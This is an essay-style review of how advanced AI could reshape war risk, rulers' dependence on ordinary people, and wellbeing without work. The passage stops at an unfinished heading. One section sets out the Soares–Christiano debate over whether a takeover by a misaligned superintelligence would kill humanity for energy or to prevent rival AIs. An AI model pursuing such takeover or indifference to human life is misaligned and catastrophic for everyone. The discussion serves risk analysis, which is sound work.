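AI could make it very hard for governments to judge each other's strength. They can count each other's planes and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI in the same way and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The rival would have reason to keep this secret, because the government would secure its computers if it found out.

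### Promises that a stronger rival could break

Fearon's second answer is that one side may be unable to make a promise the other can trust. Suppose the $100 arrives in two parts, $10 this year and $90 later. The two countries are equally strong today, but A is about to develop much better AI, which will raise its chance of winning a war to 90 per cent.

If B attacks now, it can expect $30, as before. If it waits, A can offer it the whole $10 this year. But next year fighting would lose B money, since a 10 per cent chance of $90 is worth $9 and the war would cost $20. A could then keep the entire $90. B can be sure of only $10 if it waits, so it attacks. Both would prefer to split the money evenly for good and get $50 each. A would gladly promise this, but B has no reason to believe A would keep the promise once A was stronger.

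*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to AI, argues that both problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that the lack of trustworthy promises contributes more. A country that expected a rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might conclude it had one last chance to act.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would be extremely dangerous because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Fearon himself has argued more recently that countermeasures would probably preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. Spies might also copy any breakthrough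 before it gave one side a decisive advantage.

These are good reasons to expect peace while progress looks ordinary. They would be weaker if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. A war there would probably wreck the factories, so an invader would gain little from them, but a government losing the AI race might not mind seeing them destroyed.

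*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it gained a decisive advantage. Reassuring them would be very hard if they were sure that it would. The paper presents the more likely case, where they are worried but uncertain, as more hopeful, because even partly convincing measures might keep them from attacking. In the example above, an even split would give B $5 this year and $45 later, so B would wait if it thought A was more than about 56 per cent likely to hand over the $45.

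*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) favours inspection. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it knew the other was doing the same. Arms control treaties often fail because inspectors who can check compliance can also learn military secrets. The paper suggests countries could reduce this problem by keeping the computers that train the most advanced AI away from those that run military systems. That seems sensible, though each government would have to know where all of the other's large computers are.

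### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon's third possible cause of war is a prize the two sides can't divide, such as a throne. He finds it less convincing than the other two, because rivals can nearly always pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid a war.

Land, electricity and chips are easy to divide. Two governments could also agree to share the profits of the first superintelligence, or to develop it jointly, though control of it may seem indivisible because whoever had it might be able to take everything else. They would mainly fear that whoever controlled it would stop sharing, which is again the problem of promises that can't be trusted. Powell (2006) makes this argument about indivisible stakes in general. Lotteries and side payments would not help if the winner could later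 take them back.

### Whether abundance would calm rivals

Wealth should give leaders one reason to be more cautious about war. A ruler who can already afford everything would gain little from having twice as much, but could lose it all. In Fearon's model, leaders who dislike such gambles will accept a wider range of deals. Rendall and colleagues add that growth might ease tensions between countries and that advanced AI could help monitor treaties.

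But the growth that produces abundance would also change the balance of power faster. Suppose two countries start out equal. If one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, the first is 10 per cent larger after a decade. If they grow by 30 and 20 per cent, it is more than twice as large. Both have become far richer, but the slower country has much more reason to fear its neighbour, which makes Fearon's second problem worse. Abundance would do more for peace after growth had levelled off, or if the rivals grew at similar rates.

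Factions inside a country could face the same problem. Fearon notes that a well-ordered state discourages private violence because the government can punish whoever starts it. If a few generals, officials and company heads each controlled their own machines, no government could protect them from one another. Each might accept an equal share of power but still fear that another would soon be strong enough to take that share.

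AI could also make purges less damaging to the state. Under Stalin, the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. The terror killed three of the army's five marshals and many experienced officers, which is one reason the army fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939. A ruler whose army and ministries ran on AI could kill rivals and their supporters without losing skills the state needed.

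If every faction could live in luxury, coups and purges would probably lose their appeal to ambitious men who mainly want to be rich, but luxury would not calm anyone who expected to be the next victim. A purge could also spread beyond the elite. Most of the people Stalin's police shot were ordinary people, including peasants and members of national minorities, even though the Soviet economy still needed their labour. The need for popular support therefore only weakly restrains a ruler with a loyal police force, but removing it would still make things worse.

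### Soares's case that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

AI systems might kill people for their resources even if no human wanted it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a superintelligent AI that is completely indifferent to people and all other life. He assumes only that it has goals it can pursue better with more energy and materials.

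People usually object that the rest of the solar system has far more energy, so the AI could leave the Earth alone. Soares answers that it could take both. If living things contain more energy than it takes to collect them, an indifferent AI gains by burning them. And if it built machines around the Sun to capture all the light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

His second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Killing them may be easier than watching them forever. He takes no comfort from the horses that survived the tractor, because people who like horses kept them. An AI that liked people would keep us too, but he thinks making an AI care even slightly about us is almost as hard as making it share our values completely.

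### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied under Soares's post. He agrees that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50 per cent than 99. He thinks Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

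The main drawback for an AI of sparing people would be delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people by accident, which Christiano finds more plausible than a frozen Earth. He guesses that keeping the planet habitable would slow the AI down by something like a month, which would make almost no difference to it in the long run.

People spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on things they hardly care about. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year in total. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would therefore be enough for an AI to do so. Christiano thinks an AI trained by people and shaped by contact with them could well have such a preference, though it could also have a weak preference for the opposite.

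Soares and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Soares is right that if an AI gives people no weight, any gain from killing them is a reason to do it, however small. Christiano argues that because the gain is so small, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether that weight is exactly zero. Soares says his post does not try to settle whether it is. He also suspects that an AI with a slight interest in people might replace them with something it liked better, much as people who preserve a wilderness may alter it to suit their tastes.

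Soares's fear of a second superintelligence is less persuasive. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. An AI in full control could spare those resources, though one still fighting for control might not be able to.

Christiano worries most about a fight between AI systems. A month's delay matters little to an AI without competitors, but an AI at war could lose because of it, and so might sacrifice people it would otherwise have spared. If an AI's industry grew by 18 per cent a year, a month's delay would leave it about 1.4 per cent smaller. If it doubled every month, the delay would leave it half the size of a rival that hadn't waited. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources. If he is right, the cause of extinction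 that Christiano considers most likely becomes less likely, and the outcome depends more on the winner's goals.

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is. One participant in the discussion first guessed that if a misaligned AI took over, there was a 50 per cent chance it would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. But Christiano's claim that keeping people alive would take few resources is easier to check than any theory about an AI's goals.

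### The physical cost of supporting humanity

A person eats about 2,400 kilocalories a day, which is an average of 116 watts, roughly the power of an incandescent light bulb. Eight billion people therefore need a little under one terawatt (a trillion watts) of food energy.

| | Power in terawatts | Food for 8 billion people as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Food for 8 billion people | 1 | All of it |
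| World energy use | 20 | 1 part in 20 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 1 part in 174,000 |
| Total output of the Sun | About 380 trillion | 1 part in 380 trillion |

The Sun puts out about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. An AI that captured all of the Sun's output could supply all the energy people use today, including for heating, transport and industry, with one part in 19 trillion. Leaving a gap in the machinery for the Earth's usual sunlight would be simpler and would use one part in 2 billion. These figures roughly agree with Christiano's guess.

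The small amount of energy in living things weakens the idea that an AI would burn them for fuel. Soares recalls that burning the living things on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that area. This is about right on land, but the oceans contain much less life. All life on Earth holds about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day or two, and the Sun gives off that amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An indifferent AI might still burn living things, but one with any reason to spare them would give up very little energy by doing so.

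Frase's exterminism looks unlikely in a civilisation that can use even a small part of the Sun's output. Rich people could feed everybody else without lowering their own standard of living, and after enough growth they could easily afford the expense. Anybody who killed on that scale would have to do it out of fear, hatred or complete indifference.

### Why machines could still want the farmland

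Until machines can collect the Sun's energy in space, they need land on Earth, and farming uses a lot of it. Crops and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, around a third of all land, or 6,000 square metres per person. Food from that land gives each person about 0.12 kilowatts. Solar panels covering the same 6,000 square metres and turning a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 220 kilowatts on average, nearly 2,000 times as much.

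Solar panels on all the world's farmland would produce nearly 90 times as much power as people use now. At today's growth rates, nobody would need that much for a very long time. If energy use rose by 18 per cent a year, the growth rate of output after AGI in Korinek and Suh's model, it would reach that level in about 27 years. Builders would presumably start with deserts and the sea, but some farmland would also be attractive from the start because it is flat, has roads and often lies close to existing power lines. They could outbid people who needed the food grown there.

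Nuclear fusion would take up less land, but nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. At around 70 times today's energy use, the heat from fusion plants would warm the Earth about as strongly as all of humanity's pollution since 1750 does now. Human owners would have good reason to stop before then, because they have to live on Earth. An AI that could tolerate the heat would not have that reason, and an owner at war might ignore it.

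Moving industry into space would relieve both shortages, but it would first require rockets, mines and factories, and the quickest way to build them might be to use more of the Earth. Killing people for their resources is therefore more plausible in the early decades of rapid growth than later, even though the later civilisation would be far more powerful.

People could also manage with much less land. If factories made food from electricity and wasted 95 per cent of the energy, feeding 8 billion people would take about 20 terawatts, as much as the world uses for everything today. The solar panels to supply it would cover an area the size of France, about 1 per cent of present farmland. With enough time and money, owners could take most of the remaining farmland without anybody going hungry. But they would have to build the food factories first, and a government or company racing its rivals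 might not wait.

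## Whether people could still force concessions once AI does the policing and fighting

Fear of ordinary people has often led rulers to share money or power with them. If machines replaced soldiers and police as well as workers, rulers might have much less to fear. Economically redundant people who could still win a revolt might get concessions without fighting, but those with no chance of winning would depend on the law or on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

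### Why nineteenth-century rulers extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich rulers in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote to prevent a revolution, even though the new voters would then tax them. They argue that promises of money would not have been enough to prevent one.

Ordinary people can threaten a government only some of the time, for example after a lost war or a bad harvest. Suppose they could do so in one year out of ten, and rulers paid each person $10,000 in those years to buy them off. The rulers could stop paying once the danger had passed, so each person would get only about $1,000 a year on average. The vote is worth more because it lets people set taxes even in years when they pose no threat.

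Oddly, well-organised people may therefore get money instead of power. If they could threaten revolt nine years out of ten, rulers would have to keep paying, and the same deal would be worth about $9,000 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state long before voters controlled its government, while Britain and France extended the vote.

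Britain is their most detailed case. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced a reform bill in 1831, he said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Farm labourers had been smashing threshing machines across the country for months. The 1832 act increased the electorate to 813,000, which left some 23 million people without a vote. Parliament passed a second reform act in 1867, after an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. A third act doubled the electorate in 1884. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

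Grey's words are good evidence that fear played a part. But most of the labourers who smashed the machines didn't get the vote until 1884, so the rioters were not the first to benefit. The First World War also explains some of the rise in taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry between politicians and pressure from the middle class probably helped too. Every government they discuss needed its people as workers and soldiers, so we can't tell from these cases whether fear would have been enough without that need.

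### When a revolt pays

In the model Acemoglu and Robinson set out in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the poor gain from a revolution if the rich's share of national income is larger than the share the revolution would destroy, because the poor would receive all the income that was left. Acemoglu and Robinson call this condition the revolution constraint. If a revolution would destroy 30 per cent of income, for example, the poor gain from it whenever the rich receive more than 30 per cent.

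That calculation treats victory as certain. For illustration only, we can extend it by giving the revolt a chance of success, p, and assuming that the rebels get nothing if they lose. A revolt then pays when:

p > (1 − s) / (1 − m)

| Share of income going to the rich | Chance of success needed if revolt destroys 30% | Chance of success needed if revolt destroys 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | Revolt never pays |
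| 80% | 29% | 50% |
| 95% | 7% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

Economic redundancy makes people much more willing to risk a revolt, because they have less to lose and more to win. When the rich receive 40 per cent of income, the poor need to be nearly sure of winning for a revolt to be worth the risk, but when the rich receive 95 per cent, a one in 14 chance is enough. But automated police and soldiers would reduce the chance of success, so the outcome depends on whether that chance falls faster than the chance the poor need.

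Suppose the rich's share rises steadily from 40 to 95 per cent over 20 years and a revolt would destroy 30 per cent of income. The chances of success below are invented:

| | Chance of success needed | Actual chance if force is slow to automate | Actual chance if force automates quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 86% | 60% | 60% |
| After 10 years | 46% | 50% | 20% |
| After 20 years | 7% | 5% | 5% |

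People have a credible threat for some years around the middle of the period if governments automate force slowly, but never have one if governments automate it quickly, even though people's chance of success at the start and end of the period is the same in both cases.

The formula also gives the size of the concession rulers would have to make. If the rich receive 95 per cent of income and a revolt has an even chance of success, revolting is worth 35 per cent of national income to the poor on average. They already have 5 per cent, so rulers would have to give them another 30 per cent to keep the peace. If the chance of success were 10 per cent, rulers would have to give them only 2 per cent more than they already have. If it were below about 7 per cent, rulers would not have to give them anything.

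All this exaggerates the danger of revolt in a very rich society, where people might live well on even 5 per cent of income and would be foolish to risk losing it for more. The formula fits best where the poor's share barely keeps them alive.

The share that a revolution destroys could also change. Chip factories and data centres are fragile, and their owners might be able to lock the machines remotely. But if rebels captured working machines, they wouldn't need the managers and engineers who have fled from past revolutions.

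The formula also treats the poor as a single person, although each of them would rather let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how revolutionaries overcome this problem by rewarding only those who take part. In Vietnam, the communist-led Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party preferred collective farms. A family could farm its new land straight away, while the war was still going on. Rebels against an AI economy would have less to hand out, because a share in a data centre would be worth nothing until they controlled it.

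### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states are a test of whether threats still work on rulers who don't need their people's taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each country's autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. But child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, and in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman treated its people more generously because of a rebellion.

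Oman's previous ruler, Sultan Said, was not generous. In 1968, when the country already had oil income, he budgeted 75 per cent of spending for defence and about 2 per cent for health and education together. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people".

By then, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement that wanted to overthrow the regime. In 1970, another group began attacking the Omani heartland. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing, convinced that the country needed development to avoid a revolution. By 1973, the number of schools had risen from 3 to 68 and clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos also spent heavily on the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976.

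Eibl and Hertog found a similar pattern elsewhere. After a movement seeking to take over the central state seriously threatened an oil-rich government, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years averaged 15 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have expected. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil, which found it harder to pay for both schools and soldiers. The enrolment figure is based on only nine threatened oil states, but access to health care also became more equal in a somewhat larger group.

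Oman's history is good evidence that a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still pay for their schools if they could overthrow him. It also counts against the fear that rulers take everything back once the danger has passed, because children's health in Oman kept improving for decades after the rebels lost. But Omanis had not lost the ability to cause unrest, and when they protested in 2011, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs.

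The rebels of 1970 were also fighting an army of human soldiers, and they seemed to be winning. If Said had had machines that could hold Dhofar and the towns, he might have stayed in power without increasing welfare spending. In the countries that Eibl and Hertog studied, threatened governments increased repression along with welfare. If AI made repression much cheaper, we should expect rulers to rely on it more.

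### Facial recognition after protests in China

Some governments already use AI for policing. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of unrest across China with local police contracts for facial recognition. In the three months after unrest, police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

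Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced later protests. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, rain or thunder can affect whether people in a particular area join in. They worked out which weather usually goes with unrest, then checked whether that weather had the same effect where police already owned a lot of facial recognition.

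Where the police's stock of AI software was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, protest-friendly weather had a quarter less effect on protests. Where police had both the software and the cameras, a similar increase halved the effect. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other government agencies, which suggests that the police were using the software to stop protests.

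These figures concern only the extra unrest that comes with certain weather, so they do not mean that total protests fell by a quarter or a half. The police also chose where to install the technology, so places with more of it may differ in ways that the study missed. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Even so, facial recognition makes a revolt easier to stop at the beginning, when it is weakest. Police can identify new protesters in a crowd and follow them afterwards. If the first thousand protesters expect a visit from the police, the next million may never join them. This lowers the chance of a successful revolt well before any government has robot soldiers.

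The technology is also likely to spread. Within two years of their first such contract, Chinese firms were producing about 49 per cent more software products, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. MIT News describes a cycle in which governments use AI to quell dissent and their purchases help the industry innovate.

### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

If a protest does grow, its success often depends on whether the soldiers sent to stop it obey. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't treat the families and neighbours of its own troops too badly, or the troops may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order. In Petrograd in 1917, troops fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week.

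One officer's refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators, but the government removed him and crushed the protest. Refusal protects people mainly when too many soldiers refuse for the ruler to replace them.

Automation would make soldiers much easier to replace. A ruler who needs 200,000 soldiers has to recruit from much of society, but one who needs only 200 people to run armed machines can choose each of them for loyalty and pay them $1 million a year each, or $200 million in total. Each operator would be more dangerous to the ruler than a soldier is, since a few might be able to turn the machines against the ruler. But the new rulers after such a coup would need the public no more than the old ones did.

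Developers could design machines that won't fire on unarmed crowds, and these might hold fire more reliably than frightened conscripts. But the safeguard would last only until someone changed the software, which a ruler could do faster than overcoming the moral objections of a whole army.

Rebels can use automated weapons too. In Myanmar, rebels used ordinary commercial drones to bomb army posts, which helped them capture large areas from late 2023. The army then acquired many more drones, along with equipment to jam the rebels' drones, and won back some territory. A government with an AI economy behind it could outspend unemployed rebels by far more than Myanmar's army outspent its opponents.

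### Automated forces in late 2026

No government is close to running its army with 200 people. The United States is still deciding how to organise its drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a single command to unite its drone efforts, and that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. Such a command would still need people to plan operations and to repair and supply the drones. It is also meant for war, whereas policing a city requires officers to search buildings, make arrests and tell rioters from bystanders.

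International limits are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

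Even strict rules might do little for protesters, because the conference operates under a treaty on conventional weapons that covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots. A government could comply fully with such rules and still use armed robots against demonstrators. National policing laws would therefore matter more for protesters' safety.

### Strikes, elections and sabotage

People can put pressure on rulers without fighting soldiers. Strikes work when an employer loses a lot when work stops and can't replace the strikers. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American east and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and a later agreement also limited automation.

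People in the last jobs that machines couldn't do might have even more leverage, because a whole automated economy could depend on them. But if they were, for example, a few thousand power-line engineers, owners could easily afford to pay them whatever they asked, and the engineers might not demand anything for everyone else. Once machines did every job, strikes would no longer hurt owners.

The power to strike could even pass from workers to AI companies. Carvalho thinks that leading AI companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to AI that it had come to depend on.

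Voting does not require a job, so elections could survive automation much better than strikes. Voters in a working democracy could claim a share of AI income without threatening anybody. But owners would have more reason to resist if their share of income grew. A tax of half their income would cost the rich 20 per cent of national income if they receive 40 per cent of it, but 47.5 per cent if they receive 95 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in their 2000 paper that nobody can take the vote away, but they dropped this assumption in their later book and concluded that inequality makes coups against democracy more likely.

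When a ruler ignores an election result, much depends on whether the police obey him. In Serbia in October 2000, most of the police gave way to the crowds, and President Slobodan Milošević admitted defeat. In Belarus in 2020, the police stayed loyal and arrested tens of thousands of people, and President Alexander Lukashenko kept power. If machines did the policing and obeyed whoever held office, protests against a stolen election would fail more often.

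Sabotage might survive automation better than other ways of forcing concessions, since a few people can damage a power line that they could never capture and hold. Suppose saboteurs could destroy 2 per cent of owners' income each year, and owners received 95 per cent of national income. Owners would gain by paying up to 1.9 per cent of national income to stop the sabotage. The full 1.9 per cent would raise everyone else's income by 38 per cent.

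A deal to end sabotage in exchange for a secure income would be hard to reach, because no saboteur can promise that the others will stop. Owners would probably spend the money on guards and surveillance instead. Cutting power lines also hurts hospitals and homes, so it could turn the public against the saboteurs and give the government an excuse to crack down on peaceful protest. Sabotage is therefore more likely to make neglecting people expensive for owners than to win those people a secure income.

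### Securing rights during the transition

Today, people can strike, vote and refuse orders, but most also have wages and little reason to revolt. They might no longer be able to revolt by the time they had a reason to. People who wanted protection would therefore have to demand it while they still felt fairly safe, which is much easier to do through elections than by threatening revolution.

If people are about to lose their leverage for good, they would do better to demand assets or lasting political power than a promise of yearly payments. The rulers in the earlier example faced a threat one year in ten, so they at least had to pay again every decade or so, but rulers who expected never to face another threat could pay once and stop.

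South Korea and Taiwan show how people can keep assets they gained because a government was afraid, even after the fear has passed. Both governments feared communism in the late 1940s. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Families could then live off their own land whatever the government did next, and both countries stayed fairly equal through decades of authoritarian rule. Shares in AI companies and power stations could provide similar security. But they would be less secure than a farm, because their owners would rely on a company to pay dividends and on a court to enforce payment.

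Laws could also slow the automation of force. A legislature could require human officers to approve any use of weapons inside the country. It could also divide armed machines among several authorities and let independent inspectors check whose orders the machines obey. If a president needed five commanders to join a coup, and each independently had an even chance of agreeing, all five would agree about 3 per cent of the time. The protection would be much weaker if the president could appoint all five.

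Some owners might try to delay such laws until the public could no longer threaten them, but a ruler with an obedient army of machines could still do so. In 2003, Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and a state company later took over most of his oil business. Owners who want to avoid this have good reason to support independent courts and divided control of armed machines, even if they would rather not pay for a basic income.

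## Whether people supported without work would live well or dwindle

Even if people secure a lasting income, through elections, share ownership or the threat of revolt, they might still live badly. They could lose their health, skills or sense of purpose, or have so few children that their numbers dwindle without anybody harming them.

Keynes thought people would learn to enjoy life for its own sake once they no longer had to work much, and that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy their need to do some work. But he also dreaded a general "nervous breakdown", because evolution and upbringing had prepared people to strive. He thought well-off housewives with nothing to do were already having such breakdowns, and that most of the idle rich had "failed disastrously" at living without duties or ties.

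This is weak evidence, and the housewives may have been unhappy because the professions shut them out. There is better evidence about sudden wealth from Sweden, where people who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But most of them had kept working, so we can't learn much from them about life without work.

### Why people might stop learning

Carvalho expects people's abilities to decline once AI outperforms them. His example is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program. Its first version did about as well as the median contestant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85 per cent of contestants in 2023. A pupil who hears this has less reason to learn programming. If enough pupils give up, the same program might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving. Employers would then use it more, which would discourage more pupils.

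He thinks the decline would spread from one skill to others, because practising mathematics, for example, also helps people think about other things. It would also spread from person to person, since children learn from classmates and neighbours, and pick up habits such as punctuality from adults who need them. He mentions as a precedent that literacy fell sharply in Europe after the Western Roman Empire collapsed, and even Charlemagne could barely read and write.

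Chess is a counterexample. Computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997, yet millions of people still study the game, and they use computers to get better at it. People will learn difficult things for pleasure and to beat each other. But many people learn algebra or accounting only because they need a qualification, so Carvalho's forecast is plausible for skills that are hard and dull to learn. Citizens need some of these skills, such as reading a budget, to check what their government is doing.

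Carvalho also expects people to retreat into virtual worlds. AI could make a film with the viewer as the hero, or design a partner to order, and the real world might look worse by comparison every year. He likens this to soma, the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Some of these people might be happy, especially if they shared their virtual worlds with friends. It would be much worse if they were there because they had nothing else, or if they no longer noticed that somebody was cutting their income.

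### The comparison with colonised peoples

Carvalho's closest precedent for the whole process is the effect of colonial rule on indigenous societies. Many lost the ability to support themselves, perform their rituals and govern themselves as they had for centuries, and addiction and other social problems followed. He takes this as evidence that a society's abilities can collapse.

The comparison has limits, some of which appear in his own description. Colonial governments took land and children, and banned religious ceremonies. Settlers and soldiers killed people, and imported diseases killed far more. A person who loses an office job to AI but keeps a home, a family, a language and a vote has lost much less.

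Comparisons among indigenous peoples give a better idea of what losing a livelihood does, because all of them lived under colonial rule. In the late nineteenth century, hunters destroyed most of North America's bison in little more than a decade. The economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones compared nations that had depended on the bison with those that had not. The bison nations had been among the tallest people in the world, but those born after the slaughter lost their whole height advantage. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations, and their income per person is still about 25 per cent lower. Losing a livelihood suddenly can evidently harm a people for generations, but the bison were also these nations' food, so their history is mainly a warning about redundancy without support.

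Self-government may matter as much as livelihood. In the 1990s, the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde studied youth suicide in nearly 200 indigenous communities in British Columbia. They looked for six signs that a community controlled its own affairs, such as running its own schools and health services. Over five years, communities with all six signs had no youth suicides, while those with none had extremely high rates. The communities were small, and the healthier ones may have found it easier to take control. Still, the pattern suggests that people on a basic income would do better if they also ran their own communities.

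### A village without work

*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1971 English edition; first published 1933) is the classic study of a community that lost its work. It covers Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile mill closed at the start of the Depression. The research team spent six months collecting records on 478 families, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families, according to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020).

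The villagers had plenty of free time but did less with it. Beaumont noted in a 1934 summary that they stopped reading newspapers and left the books in the free library unused. The psychologist Oeser writes that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals. The researchers classed 23 per cent of families as unbroken, 69 per cent as resigned and 8 per cent as broken. Jahoda and colleagues later described a vicious circle in which people with fewer opportunities also came to want less.

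In their summaries, Oeser reports that the villagers' health deteriorated greatly, while Beaumont reports that it improved. Both could be partly right, because the mill had been bad for workers' lungs and the villagers' food got worse after it closed.

The villagers of Marienthal were very poor, which weakens the case often cited as proof that people need work. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while apathetic ones had 19, so some of the despair probably came from poverty. The women's experience is better evidence that activity matters. Many of them had also lost jobs at the mill, but they still had a household to run, and their days stayed more structured than the men's.

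### Losing income, losing work and losing status

A person who loses a job usually loses income, something to do and the respect of others all at once. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds social contact, skills and bargaining power to the list, and argues that a society without work would need a replacement for each of them. To know which losses a basic income would leave in place, we need cases where people lost or gained only some of these things:

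| Case | Income | Work | Status compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | Fell sharply | Lost | Fell, though most neighbours were in the same position |
| Paid work in a refugee camp | Rose | Gained | Probably rose |
| The same money without work | Rose by the same amount | None | Little change |
| Unemployed Germans who retired | Hardly changed | Still none | Rose, because nobody expected them to work |
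| Universal redundancy with a good basic income | Secure | Lost | Equal to most people, far below the owners |

In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees living in camps in Bangladesh, the economist Reshmaan Hussam and several colleagues randomly gave some paid work and others the same money without work. Paid work improved psychological well-being far more than the money alone did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to carry on for a while without pay. Few people in the camps had regular jobs, so the work apparently helped even where being out of work was normal. This is evidence against the idea that people need only money. However, the camps offered very little else to do, whereas a rich society could offer clubs, sport, study and voluntary work.

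The German case shows how much unhappiness comes from falling short of what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, although their daily lives hardly changed. People who retired straight from a job became no happier on average.

Sterri therefore expects joblessness to hurt less when everybody is jobless. He points out that retired people report being happier than workers, and that adolescents and young adults are also happier than people of working age. He thinks pensioners are happier mainly because their friends don't work either. This is a good argument about shame but a less convincing one about purpose, since pensioners can look back on a career and young people have usually been able to look forward to one.

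### Deaths of despair

In 2015, the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since about 1999, while death rates for that age group kept falling in other rich countries. Much of the rise came from suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease, which they later called "deaths of despair". These causes killed about 65,000 Americans in 1995 and about 158,000 in 2017, with the increase concentrated among people without a university degree. Case and Deaton blame the slow disappearance of good jobs open to this group, which they think also weakened marriages, unions and churches.

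Their critics put more weight on drugs. The economist Christopher Ruhm estimated that worsening local economies explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. Other rich countries also lost factories, but prescription opioids and then fentanyl did not flood their towns.

Losing work still seems to harm people. One team compared American manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant had closed with similar counties where none had. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths were about 85 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In an earlier study of experienced male workers in Pennsylvania, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after a mass layoff, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later.

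Most of these men also earned less for the rest of their lives, and those who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality. A basic income might have prevented some of the deaths, but we can't estimate how many from these studies, because almost nobody in them lost a job for good and kept the income.

### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

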